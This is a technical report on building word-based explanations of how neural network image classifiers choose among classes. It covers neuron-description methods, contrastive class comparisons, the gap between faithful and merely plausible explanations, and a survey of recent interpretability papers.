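# Explaining in Words How a Neural Network Classifier Chooses Among Classes

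## What it means to explain a whole classifier in words

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "beagle", "wall clock" or "lakeside", or a product review "positive" or "negative". Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the labels on a large collection of examples. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so the result is a very long calculation with no reasons attached. Since about 2017, researchers have had automatic methods for attaching short phrases, such as "bicycle wheels" or "splashes of water", to parts of that calculation. Explaining the whole classifier would take a true account in ordinary language of why it picks one class over the others, on all the data it handles and not just on one picture. It is still unknown whether enough of these phrases,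 properly put together, could provide that account, partly because it is hard to say what the account would have to contain.

### From a picture to a decision

A network computes in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, and each later layer takes in the previous layer's output. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number, its activation, which is large for some inputs and small or zero for others. In a convolutional network, a long-standing design for images, each pattern detector runs over every position in the image and produces a grid of activations called a channel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) follows the usual convention of calling the whole channel one neuron, and this report does the same for convenience.

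Neurons near the input mostly respond to colours and textures, while neurons near the output more often respond to objects and their parts. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found this pattern in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Their examples of single neurons include a table-lamp detector in a network that classifies places and a bicycle-wheel detector in one that classifies objects.

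The last step is much simpler than anything before it. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) describes a common arrangement, in which the network averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions, so that one number per neuron remains, and then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for every class. In the notation of *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), slightly simplified, the score of a class is

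s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where a₁ to aₙ are the averaged activations of the n neurons, the same for every class, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights that connect those neurons to the class in question. The technical name for a class score is a logit. The class with the highest score is the network's decision. Many networks also add a constant to each score, and most turn the scores into probabilities by an operation called softmax (raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total), which never changes the order of the classes.

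Each product in the sum is one neuron's contribution to the class score. The contribution is zero if either the neuron's activation on the picture or its weight for the class is zero, however large the other is. Neurons in earlier layers have no such simple product, because their activations pass through further layers before they affect any score.

### Neurons, decisions and whole networks

The word "explanation" covers several different things in this field, and people often slide from one to another.

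Describing a neuron means saying what makes it active. The phrase "splashes of water" describes the inputs that strongly activate one neuron but gives no information about classes. The network might use that neuron as evidence for "seashore" or against "desert", or hardly use it at all. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a description method called MILAN, explicitly separates this task from older work on explaining individual decisions in words.

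An explanation of why a network assigned a particular class to a particular input is called local. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, generate local explanations from neuron descriptions. One attributes the class "lakeside" to water in the lower half of a photograph, mountains and volcanoes in the upper half and walkways along the bottom. Other methods aim for a word or two. The method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) gives "whisker spots" as the evidence for a cat, whereas an earlier method, based on the image as a whole, gave "cushions", a prominent but irrelevant part of the scene. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by how much the class score rises when the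 network's internal representation is shifted slightly in the direction of each phrase.

A global explanation describes how the network decides in general, either for one class or for the whole range of inputs. The system in *GLARE* (2026) lets a user ask about a class, or about two classes that the network confuses, and assembles the answer from local explanations of many images. It builds on earlier work that expresses each class as a logical formula over combinations of objects. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) used class-level explanations to build composite images. Guided by the explanation for a class, their program picked six crops from images that the network did not assign to that class and pasted them together. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, assigned the composite to the intended class for 710 of 1,000 classes.

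A global explanation, which describes a whole class, can use almost the same formula as a local explanation of one image, but it claims far more. *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization* (Guo, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) explains how a network classifies a single bird photograph by weighting each last-layer neuron by its activation times its class weight. To describe a whole class, it uses only the class weight. For example, the explanation might change from "This is an Eared Grebe because it has a red eye" to "The network recognises Eared Grebes by their red eyes", which is a claim about every Eared Grebe the network will ever process, including those with their eyes closed.

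In this report, a network-level rationale is an account of the second sort that is in words, covers the classifier's choices among all its classes, and is meant to hold over a whole data distribution (the full range of inputs the network handles). Collecting local explanations does not necessarily produce one, because a thousand true statements about a thousand lakeside photographs may have nothing in common, and their average may describe none of the photographs.

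In text classification, "rationale" has a second meaning, usually a passage taken from the input. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), the rationale for a beer's five-star rating for colour is a phrase in the review about its "ruby red-amber color". *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses the word the same way, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, distinguish these extractive rationales from free-text explanations. An extracted passage is always local because it belongs to one input.

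### How neurons get their descriptions

Most description methods start by running a large set of images through the network, recording how active a given neuron is on each, and collecting the images or image regions that activate it most. The methods differ in how they turn these into words. Bau and colleagues matched the regions against a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts, using a collection of images labeled with those concepts, many of them outlined pixel by pixel. They kept the regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent and measured how much these overlapped with each concept's regions (the shared area divided by the combined area). They named the neuron after the best-matching concept if the overlap exceeded 4 percent. A neuron that responds to something missing from the list scores poorly on this measure, even if its response is sharp.

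MILAN replaced the list with a captioning model. For each of about 20,000 neurons, three people described what the top image regions had in common, and the model learned from those 60,000 descriptions. For a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images with the highest activations and searches for a phrase that people would be likely to use for those regions but unlikely to use for neurons in general, which favours specific phrases over vague ones. One result was "splashes of water", which had no clear equivalent in the older concept lists. Oikarinen and Weng then removed the need for human descriptions by using CLIP, a model that scores how well any text fits any image. Their method compares a neuron's activations across all the images with CLIP's scores for each entry in a word list, such as the 20,000 most common English words, and picks the entry whose scores follow the activations most closely.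 Users can easily substitute any other list, and the method labelled every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

Feldhus and Kopf report that research on language models has also moved from fixed inventories of concepts to free text, which a large language model writes after reading the passages that activate a neuron. More recently, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks a description by having an image generator draw the proposed concept and measuring whether the neuron responds to the images. Descriptions are sometimes wrong, and Ji and colleagues stress that some neurons have no clear function to describe. Even a flawless set of descriptions would not explain how the network combines the neurons' outputs.

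### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For a classifier, that process is the computation that turns an input into scores. Wojciechowski and colleagues adopt both definitions for image classifiers and observe that plausibility is easy to achieve in text, because fluent sentences are agreeable to read, while faithfulness is hard.

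Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that claims to highlight the words responsible for a text classifier's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more sensible as explanations, trust those answers more, and do better at their task. Yet none of the highlighting reflects how the classifier reached its answer, so an explanation can be measurably useful and still be false. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, arguing that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model. This matters especially for classes with familiar names, because an explanation such as "It chooses gull because of the feathers" sounds right to anyone who has seen a gull, whatever the network computes.

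Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation much simpler than the network must lose information, so a critic will always be able to find inputs where it fails. They prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is, and where. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check on an explanation is worthless unless the explanation could fail it.

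Jacovi and Goldberg propose, among other things, grading faithfulness region by region, since an explanation may fit some neighbourhoods of similar inputs and not others. This is a modest refinement for explaining a single decision, but a network-level rationale depends on it. Such a rationale relies on the consistency assumption, which is that the network decides for a class in the same way across the whole distribution. Whether real classifiers do so is an empirical question. If a network recognises some gulls by their feathers and others by the harbour behind them, a rationale that mentions only feathers is faithful for at most part of the class.

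### Gulls, planes and boats

Suppose all of that goes well: every description is accurate and the network is perfectly consistent. It still takes some care to say why the classifier chooses as it does. An invented network, far smaller than any real one, is enough to show the problem. Its last layer has four neurons, which respond to feathers, metal, water and sky and to nothing else, and it sorts pictures into three classes with these weights:

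| Neuron | Gull | Plane | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Metal | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Water | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sky | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A photograph of a gull above the sea produces activations of 1 for feathers, 0 for metal, 1 for water and 1 for sky. The gull score is 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 4, the plane score is 0 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 0, and the boat score is −1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 1, so the network classifies the photograph as a gull.

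The obvious explanation lists whatever raised the winning score: gull, because of feathers, water and sky. Each item on the list did make a positive contribution to the gull score. But the network did not choose gull because its score was 4. It chose gull because 4 is more than 0 and more than 1, and what a neuron does to the gull score matters only in comparison with what it does to the others. The gap between two class scores is a contrast, and it splits up neuron by neuron just as a single score does:

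| Neuron | Gull over plane | Gull over boat |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 2 | 3 |
| Metal | 0 | 0 |
| Water | 2 | −1 |
| Sky | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Water raises the gull score by 1 and lowers the plane score by 1, so it favours gull over plane by 2. It also raises the boat score by 2, so it favours boat over gull by 1. Removing the water from the photograph lowers the gull score from 4 to 3 but increases gull's lead over boat from 3 to 4. Sky also raises the gull score by 1, but it raises the plane score by the same amount, so it does not help separate gull from plane.

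A neuron's contribution to a single class's score is also partly arbitrary. If we subtract 1 from the sky neuron's weight for all three classes, the sky row becomes 0, 0, −1. All three scores for any picture then shift by the same amount, so every decision and probability stays the same. But sky now counts as evidence against boat rather than evidence for gull. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, showed the same thing for models that add up a separate term for each input feature, as a classifier's last layer does for each neuron. Their six toy models, each with three classes and one feature, make identical predictions, even though all three score curves rise in one model, fall in another and oscillate in a third. With only two classes, a single curve can represent the choice, so this ambiguity does not arise.

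Only the differences between classes affect which one wins. The contribution of sky to the gull score is a fact about the network's computation, but on its own it does not explain the choice. This holds even though a network with shifted weights is a different network.

Real classifiers show the same effects. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) divided the score gap between pairs of classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection, among automatically extracted concepts, each a blend of neurons. When they compared beagles with English foxhounds, which their ResNet-50 often mixes up, one of the ten beagle concepts pushed the decision towards foxhound. Another ranked high for beagles generally but did little to tell the two breeds apart. Several concepts raised both scores, as evidence for "hound" or "dog" would, so their effects partly cancelled out. Against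 the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more of the same concepts favoured the beagle.

Visser and colleagues call evidence shared when it affects both classes' scores alike, one-sided when it affects only one, and contrastive when it supports one class while suppressing the other. In the invented network, sky is shared between gull and plane. Feathers are one-sided between gull and plane but contrastive between gull and boat, so the label depends on both the neuron and the pair of classes being compared. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which treats contrastive explanation as a problem in logic, gives the example that being unable to fly does not help distinguish a cat from a dog but does distinguish both from a crow.

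Comparing the winning class with all its rivals at once can hide how a feature affects each individual comparison. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reports that tracing influence back from a class's probability, rather than from its score as many methods do, produces a weighted comparison of this kind. For the gull photograph, boat gets about 73 percent of the weight and plane 27 percent, because boat is the closer rival, and the net effect of water is roughly −0.2. That figure is correct as an average, but it suggests that water hardly matters, even though water supplies half of gull's lead over plane and is the only thing in the photograph that favours boat over gull.

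A rationale for several classes therefore has to contrast them. This is easy for the invented network because its weights, and so the differences between them, are the same for every picture. Feathers and water favour gull over plane, and metal favours plane. Feathers and, more weakly, sky favour gull over boat, while metal and, more weakly, water favour boat. Water favours boat over plane, and feathers and sky mildly favour plane. Metal makes no difference between boat and plane, though a reader might have expected it to matter most for them.

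A classifier with three classes has only three pairs to contrast, but one with 1,000 classes has 499,500. Subtracting the gull–plane contrast from the gull–boat contrast gives the plane–boat contrast, so 999 contrasts with one reference class determine all the others numerically. Verbal descriptions of contrasts can't be subtracted as precisely, so anyone who writes a rationale for a large classifier has to choose which contrasts to spell out. The pairs that the network confuses are the natural place to begin.

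## Adding up neuron descriptions by their effect on each class

Real classifiers that end in a weighted sum are like the gull network but larger. ResNet-50, for example, has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer instead of four. If combining neuron descriptions can produce a rationale at all, the last hidden layer is the best place to try.

Everything in the picture that affects the decision passes through this layer's neurons, so a complete list of their contributions includes all the evidence. Over any set of pictures, a neuron's average contribution to a contrast between two classes is its average activation times the difference between its weights for those classes, so going from one picture to many requires no new approximation. Neurons this close to the output also often respond to objects and their parts, which ordinary language tends to have words for.

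The descriptions have to summarize all the earlier computation, so a contribution of 2 from "feathers" is informative only to the extent that "feathers" describes the neuron accurately.

In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) tried a version of this on much smaller networks. They trained a network with one hidden layer, pruned its superfluous connections and extracted if–then rules from what remained. According to *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), one set of rules gave the class from the hidden neurons' rounded activations, another gave those activations from the inputs, and merging the two sets produced rules that gave the class directly from the inputs.

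### Bird captions as a source of words

Guo and colleagues replaced the rules with probabilities. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on almost 12,000 bird photographs, each of which came with five captions. They split the captions into adjective–noun pairs such as "red eye", which gave them a vocabulary of 9,649 attributes without anyone having to label any neurons.

Their first formula measures how well an attribute t describes a neuron f. Slightly simplified, it is

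p(t | f) = p(t) × Σ p(f | x), summed over the images x whose captions mention t

Here p(f | x) is the neuron's averaged activation on the image, rescaled by a normalising function. A neuron that is very active on photographs whose captions mention red eyes gets a high value for "red eye". The factor p(t) favours distinctive phrases, so "orange beak" gets more weight than "small bird", which appears in far more captions. Each neuron gets a weighted list of attributes instead of a single phrase, which makes sense because Guo and colleagues found that many neurons respond to more than one thing.

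The second formula explains why the network assigned image x to class c:

p(t | x, c) = Σ p(t | f) × N(a × w), summed over all neurons f

where a is the neuron's activation on the image, w is its weight for the class, and N is the normalising function again. An attribute scores highly if it describes neurons that contributed a lot to the class score. The top five attributes go into a fixed sentence of the form "This is a … because it has …". Guo and colleagues deliberately avoided having a language model write the sentence, on the grounds that a second network would add uncertainty of its own.

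For a whole class, only the class weight remains:

p(t | c) = Σ p(t | f) × N(w), summed over all neurons f

This last formula comes closest to a network-level rationale, but it has the least evidence to support it. *Semantic Network Interpretation* (Guo and Farrell, 2018), a later version of the work, restates the other formulas as proportionalities and gives no formula for whole classes.

### What the independence assumptions cost

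The first formula assumes that, given the image, the neuron's activity is independent of the attribute, so every phrase in a caption gets equal credit for that activity. If a neuron responds only to heads, the wing colours in the caption get as much credit as the head colours. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the number of images to correct it. Across thousands of photographs, a detector of yellow heads should be active on birds with all sorts of wings, so the wing attributes should average out.

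That works only for attributes that vary separately, and the features of a bird species occur together. Suppose a neuron responds only to the shape of an Eared Grebe's neck. The photographs that activate it are mostly of Eared Grebes, and their captions mention black heads and red eyes, so the neuron's description includes "black head" and "red eye". The neuron probably has a large weight for Eared Grebe, since it is good at detecting them. The explanation will then be that the bird is an Eared Grebe because of its red eye, even though this neuron doesn't respond to the eye. More generally, the descriptions of the neurons that matter most for a species are likely to come from that species' captions, so the explanations will tend to resemble a field guide whatever the neurons detect.

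The tests in the paper only partly address this worry. In one, Guo and colleagues used the attribute weights to point to an attribute's location in the photograph, and counted how often the point was close to the correct body part, within a distance of 30 percent of the bird's size. It was that close 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when every attribute had the same weights and 28.3 percent for random points. The descriptions clearly contain some information about location, but the same-weights version already achieved more than half of the improvement over random points. Another test measured how closely the explanations resembled human captions. This checks whether an explanation describes the bird, which a caption-writing program could also do without access to the classifier. In the later version, people judged 80.1 percent of the neurons' top five attributes to be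 accurate.

Both of the other formulas also assume that a neuron's description applies equally well in every image. Guo and colleagues suggest that neurons with several meanings can be used to interpret each other. Suppose one neuron responds to both blue heads and black heads, and another responds only to blue heads. If both are active, the head is probably blue, and if only the first is active, it is probably black. This reasoning is sound, but the formula handles only the first case. If the first neuron's description gives the two colours equal weight, blue scores higher when both neurons are active, because two neurons support blue and only one supports black. When only the first is active, the colours tie, because the sum cannot count the second neuron's inactivity as evidence against blue.

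### Negative weights

A probability cannot be negative, but a weight can, and Guo and colleagues do not specify what their normalising function does with negative weights. The choice matters a great deal. These are the boat weights from the gull network under four common ways of turning numbers into shares that add up to 1:

| Neuron | Weight for boat | Negatives set to zero | Signs dropped | Lowest weight raised to zero | Softmax |
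|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | −1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Metal | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Water | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

None of the four methods can show that feathers count against boat. Dropping the signs makes feathers a reason for boat. Raising all the weights until the lowest is zero makes sky a reason for boat, although sky has no effect on the boat score. Softmax gives every neuron a small positive share, which seems to matter little with four neurons but could add up to a lot with 2,048.

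Normalising also discards the overall size of the weights, which makes it harder to compare classes. Guo and colleagues propose explaining why the network chose one bird over another by comparing the two lists of attributes. In their example, the network classified a Tree Sparrow as a Chipping Sparrow. The sentence for Tree Sparrow lists a black throat, a white breast, a short beak and a brown and red crown. The sentence for Chipping Sparrow replaces the black throat with a long tail and is otherwise identical. They conclude that the network mistakenly treats a long tail as the distinguishing feature. That may be right, but the white breast could equally have caused the error if it raised both scores and raised Chipping Sparrow's more. Comparing the lists for gull and boat would also hide the effect of water.

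The remedy is to forget about probabilities and keep the signed products. A contrast has no need for numbers that add up to 1.

### Weighting by what neurons actually do

The class formula also ignores how often each neuron is active on real data, so a neuron that is never active on a photograph of a gull could still rank first among the reasons for the class "gull". Multiplying each weight by the neuron's average activation over the photographs that the network classifies as gulls fixes this, because in the last layer the result is the neuron's average contribution to the class. The average can still hide differences between kinds of gull photograph.

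To try this on the gull network, we need to invent some averages. Suppose that the data contain equal numbers of gulls, planes and boats, that the network classifies them all correctly, and that the four neurons behave as follows:

| Neuron | Average activation, gulls | Average activation, all photographs | Gull weight minus plane weight | Average contribution, gulls | Change from the average photograph |
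|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Metal | 0.1 | 0.5 | −3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Water | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Sky | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 2.7 | 2.6 |

Metal is the most important neuron for this contrast by weight alone, but it contributes very little once we multiply the weights by the activations in gull photographs. The rationale then becomes "gull over plane because of feathers and, to a lesser extent, water". The same calculation for gull over boat gives 2.7 for feathers, 0.7 for sky, −0.3 for metal and −0.6 for water, a total of 2.5. Water therefore raises gull's score relative to plane but lowers it relative to boat, as it did in the single photograph.

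One of the main reasons the network doesn't classify gulls as planes is that gulls have no metal, but a silent neuron contributes almost nothing, however much its silence matters. The last column of the table therefore compares the gull photographs with the average photograph and shows where the change in gull's lead over plane comes from. In this comparison, having less metal than average counts exactly as much as having more feathers, while water hardly matters because gull photographs contain only slightly more of it than the rest. Both columns are correct, but the first accounts for the size of gull's lead and the second accounts for what sets gull photographs apart from the others. A written rationale has to make clear which of the two it is reporting, or readers will reasonably wonder why metal is missing from the explanation.

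*WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024) comes close to the first repair. It ranks the neurons for a class by their average contribution over images of that class, and names each neuron using CLIP. It also ranks the neurons for each individual image. A user can compare an image's ranking with the ranking for its class, and a large mismatch is a warning that the prediction may be unreliable. Unfortunately, the method uses the absolute value of each contribution, so a neuron that lowers the class score ranks as high as one that raises it by the same amount. Averaging over real images probably reduces this problem, because neurons that lower a class's score are often barely active on its images. The likely exception is classes that look alike, which are the ones we most want explained.

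### Ten neurons and a language model

Most recent work has instead sought richer explanations of single images. The pipeline of Wojciechowski and colleagues is a good example because they tested it more directly than most.

Their pipeline chooses neurons by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which starts with the score of the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to each neuron's activation times its weight. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the next layer down, and so on towards the input. At the last hidden layer, each neuron's share equals its contribution to the class score. In earlier layers, the way the score is divided is a convention, and other conventions would give different results.

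The program keeps the ten neurons with the highest relevance. MILAN supplies a phrase for each one, and the program uses a three-by-three grid to record where in the picture the neuron was active. GPT-4 then turns this list into a paragraph. The classifier was a ResNet18, the smallest of the ResNet family, and it was right on only 41.4 percent of the validation images. Wojciechowski and colleagues say that accuracy was not their goal, but it affects how we should read their results because a weak classifier's decisions may be easier to overturn than a strong one's.

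They compared their explanations with those of two older systems, one that writes captions and one that answers questions about images and justifies its answers. In the covering experiment, people read an explanation and placed white rectangles over the parts of the image that it gave as reasons, covering up to half of the image. In the highlighting experiment, people left only those parts visible. In the neuron-masking experiment, people read the explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN descriptions. The experimenters then ran the classifier again with those neurons switched off. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, with the average drop in the predicted class's probability in brackets.

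| Explanation | Covering | Highlighting | Neuron masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning system | 50% (0.26) | 80% (0.38) | 20% (0.06) |
| Question-answering system | 60% (0.30) | 84% (0.40) | 19% (0.07) |
| Neuron descriptions | 88% (0.46) | 66% (0.26) | 66% (0.34) |

For covering and masking, a larger change is better, and for highlighting, a smaller one is. The neuron-based explanations did best each time.

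The masking result is the most striking. People used a paragraph of ordinary English to find neurons whose removal changed two thirds of the decisions. The effect kept growing as the experimenters removed more neurons, whereas for the older systems it levelled off after the first. But the experiment does not test whether the descriptions are true. Suppose MILAN describes a neuron as "clocks" when it actually responds to round white things. The paragraph mentions clocks, the reader looks for "clocks" in the list, and the experimenters switch off the right neuron. A wrong description works as well as a correct one if the paragraph and the list both use it. The experiment does establish that the procedure picks out influential neurons and that GPT-4 keeps enough of their labels for readers to find them.

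Covering is a better test of the descriptions, because people had to find the described things in the picture. But white rectangles over much of an image disrupt a classifier anyway, and even covering what the captions mentioned changed half of the decisions. The neuron-based explanations were also much longer than the others, so people may have covered more of the image for them. In the highlighting test, where only the mentioned parts were visible, the classifier's decision still changed on 66 percent of the images, so those parts were usually not enough to produce the original decision.

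The final step, in which GPT-4 writes the text, introduces some errors of its own. Human judges found invented content in 8 percent of the texts and omissions in 44 percent. When Llama 3 70B, an open model, wrote the texts instead, those figures rose to 46 percent and 64 percent. The judges still considered 58 percent of the texts acceptable overall in both cases, so general approval is a poor guide to faithfulness.

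The omissions are partly deliberate. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to leave out detected objects that do not fit the class, such as animal heads for the class "dentist", and never to mention that it has done so. This makes the text more pleasant to read, but it removes the evidence that someone checking the classifier would want to see. If the network had learned to recognise dentists by the animal posters in their waiting rooms, the explanation would leave that out. GPT-4 can also reinterpret a description that does not fit. For a picture of a volcano, one neuron's description was something like a gush of water, and GPT-4 suggested in the finished text that this could be interpreted as lava.

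These explanations are all local, and the ten selected neurons change from one image to the next. When the experimenters covered part of an image and ran the pipeline again, an average of 78 percent of the selected neurons changed. The relevance scores are also computed from the predicted class alone, so they explain that class's score but not its lead over any other class. One could instead average signed contributions over a class and give GPT-4 the contrasts, but Wojciechowski and colleagues did not do this, so we can't tell from their results how well it would work.

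### Newer methods for single images

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the modern method most similar to Guo and colleagues' image formula. It uses CLIP to give each channel a meaning, then combines the meanings with the same kind of class weights. It explains one input at a time, pairing the text with a heatmap that shows where in the image the evidence lies.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) also does this, for an older image classifier called VGG16. Its pipeline finds the five channels most relevant to a prediction. GPT-4o then names the pattern common to the images that best represent each channel, relates each pattern to the picture being classified, and summarises the results. For a photograph of an American chameleon, the summary attributes 40.62 percent of the influence to "lizards", 21.35 percent to elongated shapes, 21.29 percent to green leaves or stems,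 8.60 percent to scaly texture and 8.14 percent to circular holes, which in this case meant the eye. These figures add up to exactly 100, so they appear to be shares of the five channels' combined relevance, and they do not show how much the hundreds of other channels contributed.

The second step gives GPT-4o a lot of freedom. One of the most relevant channels for a picture of a cheeseburger responded to wooden sticks and pipes lying side by side, and in this picture it was active on the French fries. GPT-4o wrote that the network had recognised French fries, which supported "cheeseburger" because people often eat the two together. That may be right, but the channel may instead respond to parallel edges of any sort, and GPT-4o may have added the link between fries and cheeseburgers itself. To evaluate the system, Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers about eight images. The volunteers found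 the explanation useful in 92 percent of cases for the most relevant channel, but in fewer than 60 percent for each of the other four. These ratings measure plausibility, and the study included no test in which switching off the named channels changed the decision.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* presents a method called TEXTER, which adds up the neurons first and then describes the result, the reverse of the usual order. TEXTER picks the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction and generates an artificial image that makes them all as active as possible. It then translates the classifier's response to that image into CLIP's terms and retrieves the best-fitting phrases from a list of about 130. This avoids having to combine phrases, the step that caused problems for Guo and colleagues. To check that the artificial images preserved the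 relevant evidence, the researchers fed them back into the classifier. ResNet-50 assigned 92 percent of them to the same class as the original image. A vision transformer, a more recent design, did so for only 11 percent, but this rose to 99 percent when the researchers first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that re-expresses them using many more units, few of which are active at once.

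TEXTER explains a single image with respect to any class the user chooses. When a network misclassified a water snake as a stick insect, the phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", and those for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation". Neither explanation depends on the other class's score, so the two do not form a contrast between the classes. There is also reason for caution about how sensible the phrases sound, because the candidates come from language models that were given the class name and told to list its typical features. Almost anything the method retrieves will therefore suit the class.

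The main evaluation compared the phrases with TEXTER's own artificial images, and the paper acknowledges that such measures do not establish whether the classifier used the evidence described. A more direct test measured how the target class's score rose as the regions of the original image matching each phrase appeared on a blank background. For ResNet-50, TEXTER's phrases scored 0.490 and phrases drawn at random from the same list scored 0.482. The margins were wider for the other networks, but the small gap for ResNet-50 is still troubling.

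### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) start from a philosophical view of reasons as having strength, counting for or against a conclusion, and combining with one another. They propose treating neurons as reasons in this sense and measuring how strongly each neuron favours a proposition such as "this image shows a 3".

The calculation uses a sample of labelled inputs. A neuron's reasons vector is just the list of its activations on all of them. To find the neuron's strength for a class, give every input in the sample equal weight, then multiply each input's weight by e raised to the power of the neuron's activation on it. Inputs that excite the neuron now count for more. The strength is

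½ × log (odds of the class after reweighting ÷ odds of the class before)

where the odds of a class are the total weight of its inputs divided by the total weight of all the others.

For example, suppose a sample contains two gulls, a plane and a boat, so the odds of gull start at 1. If the feathers neuron activates at 1 on both gulls and 0 on the others, reweighting multiplies the odds by e, and the neuron's strength for gull is ½. If the metal neuron activates at 1 on the plane and the boat and 0 on the gulls, its strength for gull is −½. The effect of missing metal disappeared when we averaged contributions over gulls, but it shows up here because the sample includes other classes. Hornischer and Leitgeb give the example of a neuron in a small network that reads handwritten digits. Its strength for the digit 3 is 2.36, so reweighting by its activations multiplies the odds of a 3 by about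 112.

The strengths are computed from a sample of inputs, so they describe the network's behaviour across a distribution of inputs rather than a single decision. They are signed, and one neuron can favour several classes to different degrees. The method works for any layer. The reasons vector for a group of neurons is the sum of their individual vectors, but the group's strength for a class is not always the sum of the individual strengths.

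These strengths differ from contributions because they are calculated from the neuron's activations and the correct labels, without the weights that connect the neuron to the class scores. Suppose water appears in one of the two gull photographs and in the boat photograph, again with an activation of 1. Its strength for gull is then zero, although the gull network gives it a positive weight. Conversely, a neuron could be an excellent indicator of gulls and have no effect on the network's decision. The strengths measure what a neuron's activity is evidence for, but finding out whether the network uses that evidence requires an experiment.

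Hornischer and Leitgeb ran such experiments. In the digit network, they took the 20 neurons in a late layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit, and replaced each neuron's activation a with its mean activation minus 3a. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time. Pushing the answer towards one chosen digit was harder, working about 60 percent of the time for most digits. They also tested a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Altering ten neurons in its last layer reversed 97.9 percent of its correct "positive" answers, and a similar change reversed 98.6 percent of its correct "negative" ones. These interventions are much more drastic than switching a neuron off, since they can push activations well outside their usual range, but the changes went in the direction that the strengths predicted.

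The only words the method supplies are the names of the classes. It can show that a neuron strongly favours the digit 3, but not whether the neuron responds to a curve, a gap or a thick pen stroke. Neuron descriptions could provide this detail, and signed strengths measured over a distribution suit a network-level rationale better than relevance scores for one photograph. Hornischer and Leitgeb do not try to combine the descriptions with the strengths. They suggest looking at how the weights connect reasons in one layer to reasons in the next, and leave open whether the resulting network of reasons would be simple enough for people to understand.

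## Following groups of neurons through several layers

The last layer of the gull network shows that feathers favour gull over plane by 2, but not how the network recognises feathers. Two classifiers could have the same last-layer weights, and each could have a neuron that is active on every gull photograph anyone has tried, so that both neurons are described as "feathers". The first classifier's neuron might respond to fine parallel lines on a white surface, and the second's to anything white against blue. A weighted sum over the last layer would give both classifiers the same rationale, although the second would tend to mistake white planes for gulls.

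Tracing back through the earlier layers would reveal the difference and show what "feathers" stands for. It would not add evidence for gull, because it only divides the same 2 points again among the neurons in those layers.

### Groups instead of single neurons

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) argue in *NeurFlow* that explanations should follow groups of neurons that share a feature, rather than single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and several neurons often respond to the same thing, so one neuron's activation rarely shows what is in the picture. Two such neurons together can identify something that neither identifies alone, as in Guo and colleagues' example of the blue and black heads. Cao and colleagues infer that networks themselves work with groups of neurons, a hypothesis that their experiments support only indirectly. Explaining by groups is still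 attractive because it leaves fewer parts to describe.

Their measure of how strongly a group responds follows the same reasoning. They divide each neuron's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean across the group. If five neurons are all at 0.8, the mean is 0.8, but if one drops to 0.01, the mean falls to 0.33. An inactive neuron therefore counts as evidence that the feature is absent, which was not possible with the sum that Guo and colleagues used for bird attributes.

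### How NeurFlow builds a tree for a class

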